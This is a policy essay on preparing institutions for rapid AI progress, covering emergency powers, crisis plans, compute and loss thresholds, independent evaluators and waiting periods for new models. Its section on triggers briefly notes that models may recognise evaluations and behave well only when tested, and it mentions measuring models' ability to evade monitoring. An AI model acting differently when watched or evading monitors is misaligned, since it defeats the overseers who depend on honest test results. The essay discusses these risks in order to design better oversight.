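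A power granted in advance can fail because its wording is too narrow, as with the 1899 ban on gas projectiles, which didn't cover gas released from cylinders. It can also require so much evidence that an agency stops using it, as happened with OSHA's emergency standards. A broad power avoids both problems but is easier to abuse. Published criteria, a short time limit and quick court review would reduce that danger without delaying the first response by months.

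Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with that law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Keeping state powers gives the public a second chance if the federal government doesn't act, but a company may face several sets of rules at once.

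### Crisis plans

Legal authority is of little use if officials spend the first month of a crisis deciding who is in charge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recounts that even during the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A crisis plan can name the decision-makers, set out what evidence they need and include drafts of the orders they might sign. Rehearsing the plan would reveal steps that take too long, such as a notice period that nobody can waive.

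Faster decisions can also be worse. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led the United States to take a much riskier course. This is a good reason to think through difficult choices while there is time, and to make the first step in any plan reversible.

In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that cryptographers formed an emergency review group in response. They had time to organise because the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power. If the attack had been practical, they would have wanted the group in place beforehand.

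Plans also work poorly for events that planners find hard to believe. Allied commanders at Ypres were warned of gas two weeks ahead and ignored the warning. One country also can't rehearse for both sides of an international crisis, though shared communication channels help. Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Triggers

A trigger commits an institution to act when a measurement passes a set level, which saves officials from spending time arguing about whether the evidence is strong enough. The most common trigger in AI law is the amount of computing power used in training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls such thresholds imperfect but among the best options for identifying models that need further scrutiny. Companies know roughly how much computing power a training run will use before they start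 it, so this trigger gives early warning.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were basing laws on the size of training runs just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when in use. Raising or lowering the legal threshold would not solve this problem, because the threshold would still measure the size of the training run.

Other triggers are based on AI's role in research. The think tank IFP proposes that officials specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a limit for each. If companies exceeded a limit, the government would give them incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely. These limits target takeoff more directly than a limit on computing power does, but companies hold most of the data and could classify the same work in several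 ways.

A trigger also needs a consequence decided in advance. Constantin reports that Anthropic announced it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and a few weeks later announced a 14-day wait before using new models for such research. If a company chooses its response only after it passes the threshold, it still has to have the debate that the trigger was meant to settle beforehand.

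Tests used as triggers can saturate. If a government sets its trigger at a score of 90% on a test, and models go from near zero to 90% in eight months, the trigger may give almost no warning. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month and secret questions that developers can't train on.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose that one new model in twenty is truly dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Requiring a second positive result from an independent test of the same quality would cut the false alarms to about 10, but the share of dangerous models missed would rise from 10% to 19%. An institution can avoid some of this trade-off by examining a model more closely after one positive test and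 restricting it only after two.

Real tests would not be fully independent, since a model that behaves well because it recognises one test may recognise the other too. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations, and he expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable.

### Standing evaluators

Someone has to run these tests before a crisis. Sarma and colleagues want sustained funding for evaluators outside the leading laboratories. They name METR and Epoch AI as well as the British and American government institutes, which already do part of the work. Unlike an expert panel assembled after an incident, a standing body already has results from the last model to compare with each new one.

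Evaluators can do more if they work inside the companies, mainly because they can notice dangers earlier. If they noticed a danger two months sooner, the three-month response in the illustration would be late about 10% of the time instead of 14%. Amodei wants a law to give them employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

This gain disappears if the evaluators can't tell anyone what they find. They may also come to depend on the goodwill of the company they are examining. A law could protect their access and require them to report serious findings to the government, though companies might then become more guarded about what they show evaluators.

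### Limits on pretraining loss

Slowing AI development would give every institution more time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls this "pacing" and defines it as moderating when AI systems above a given level of ability are developed within a jurisdiction. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

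Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as developing a successor to reading a model's written reasoning, and would then negotiate the next limit. Loss is useful because it can be measured for any base model and doesn't depend on guessing which dangerous skill will appear first.

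Comparing different companies' models by their loss is hard because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a 25% chance. One treats the word as a single token and has a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a 50% chance, and has a loss of 0.69 per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of this distortion, and OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard to make.

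Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would catch such an obvious trick, but a company could choose training data that raised the loss in subtler ways. It might do so for ordinary reasons, making it hard to say what counts as cheating.

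The most serious problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that a company can greatly improve a model after pretraining. A limit set at GPT-4o's loss would have allowed OpenAI to build o3, which was far more capable. Kaplan raised this objection in reply to Pachocki, along with two others, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Companies can shift the measured loss by changing their training or test format, and a limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather combine measures of general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

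Larsen and colleagues think further training may already be enough to turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. They also worry about an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that builds up while a limit is in force. If a company then broke the limit, or a rival stole its methods, much of the delayed progress could arrive at once instead of gradually, even though the limit was meant to give institutions more time.

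Even so, Larsen and colleagues favour a limit on loss, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it. They expect companies could correct its rules as problems appeared, and an overhang is harmful on balance only if the later burst does more harm than the delay did good. Nearly every form of pacing creates some overhang. Limiting how much computing power goes to research leaves companies with chips they can quickly switch back to research, and delaying a model's use leaves them with a finished model ready to use.

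Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers limits on computing power and delays in deployment, and doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. This is a problem for any limit that depends on a safety milestone, since companies will be under pressure to declare that they have reached it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for moving slowly through the range of abilities where safety work is most useful, and adjusting the pace as evidence comes in. Easing limits gradually would also release an overhang in smaller pieces.

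### Waiting periods for new models

As a first step to address the feedback loop, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law should require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

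*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14 days wholly inadequate and optimistically supposes that a takeoff would need six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six of 60 days to almost a year. If these delays lengthened the median warning in the abrupt case by that much, the three-month response would be late about 9% of the time with the 14-day waits and 4% with the 60-day waits. The 30-month law would still be late more than half the time with the 60-day waits.

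These figures assume that nothing else advances during the wait. In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model, and rivals with their newest ones. A company could also delay the official end of training, or claim that a model didn't advance the frontier. A legal waiting period would bind domestic rivals too, but it would need inspectors who could see how companies used their models internally.

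OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed broader limits on the same day as Amodei's essay. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, companies would agree on how far AI could exceed human intelligence and prove that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. No existing test can measure the gap between AI and human intelligence well, so these thresholds would be even harder to define than a limit on loss.

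### The case for waiting

Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that governments often gain by letting a technology develop before they regulate it. The argument draws on real options theory, in which the chance to invest later is valuable in itself. The blog Technology Liberation Front applies three conditions for such cases from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck: the decision must be hard to reverse, its benefits must be uncertain, and the decision-maker must have some freedom over when to act. Regulation often meets all three, and it is hard to reverse because lawmakers rarely repeal rules and companies reorganise themselves around them.

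Early rules can make mistakes hard to correct. For example, lawmakers adopted thresholds for training compute shortly before companies turned to other ways of improving their models. Early rules can also protect the companies that help write them. David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and small developers can't.

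Rinehart adds that waiting doesn't leave AI ungoverned. The US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that relate to it, and agencies can use existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls. Also, if officials repeatedly halt models that turn out to be harmless, companies will resist the next order and the public may ignore the next warning.

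*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some problems will arrive before AI is capable enough to help governments deal with them. For other problems, it accepts that waiting might help, because more capable AI could help governments analyse risks and draft rules. Another reason to act early is that agreements to share power are easier to reach before anyone knows who will end up with the most.

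### When being late costs more

A simple comparison shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a government receives a warning that has a 20% chance of being right. It can begin a three-month response now, or wait six months and find out for certain. Waiting turns the response into roughly a nine-month one, which in the earlier illustration raises the chance of being late from 14% to 31%, or by 17.7 percentage points before rounding. Acting now has an 80% chance of being a false alarm. Acting is better if the loss from being late is more than

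0.80 ÷ (0.20 × 0.177) ≈ 23

times the cost of a false alarm.

An unfair hiring program would probably not meet that test. Its victims can seek compensation and the employer can stop using it, so waiting six months for evidence may well lead to a better rule. An AI system that could help someone start a pandemic probably would meet it, because delaying a product by a few months is a very small harm compared with millions of deaths. A serious cyberattack could meet it or not, depending on whether the targets can restore their systems quickly.

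The calculation overstates the value of waiting because it assumes six months would settle such questions completely, which rarely happens. But the harm it counts from a false alarm should include the lost trust that would weaken later warnings. Many warnings deserve a probability far below 20%. At 1%, the loss would have to be about 560 times the harm from a false alarm to justify acting without waiting, which is still low enough to justify a minor precaution against a catastrophe.

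For a law that takes 30 months, the threshold at a 20% chance rises from 23 to almost 90, because the law would probably be late even if lawmakers didn't wait. Rushing a detailed statute after an alarming signal therefore gains less than having a quick measure ready. Option theory also supports preparing in advance. Rinehart describes regulators as holding their authority in reserve until they know more, but they can do that only if a legislature has already granted it.
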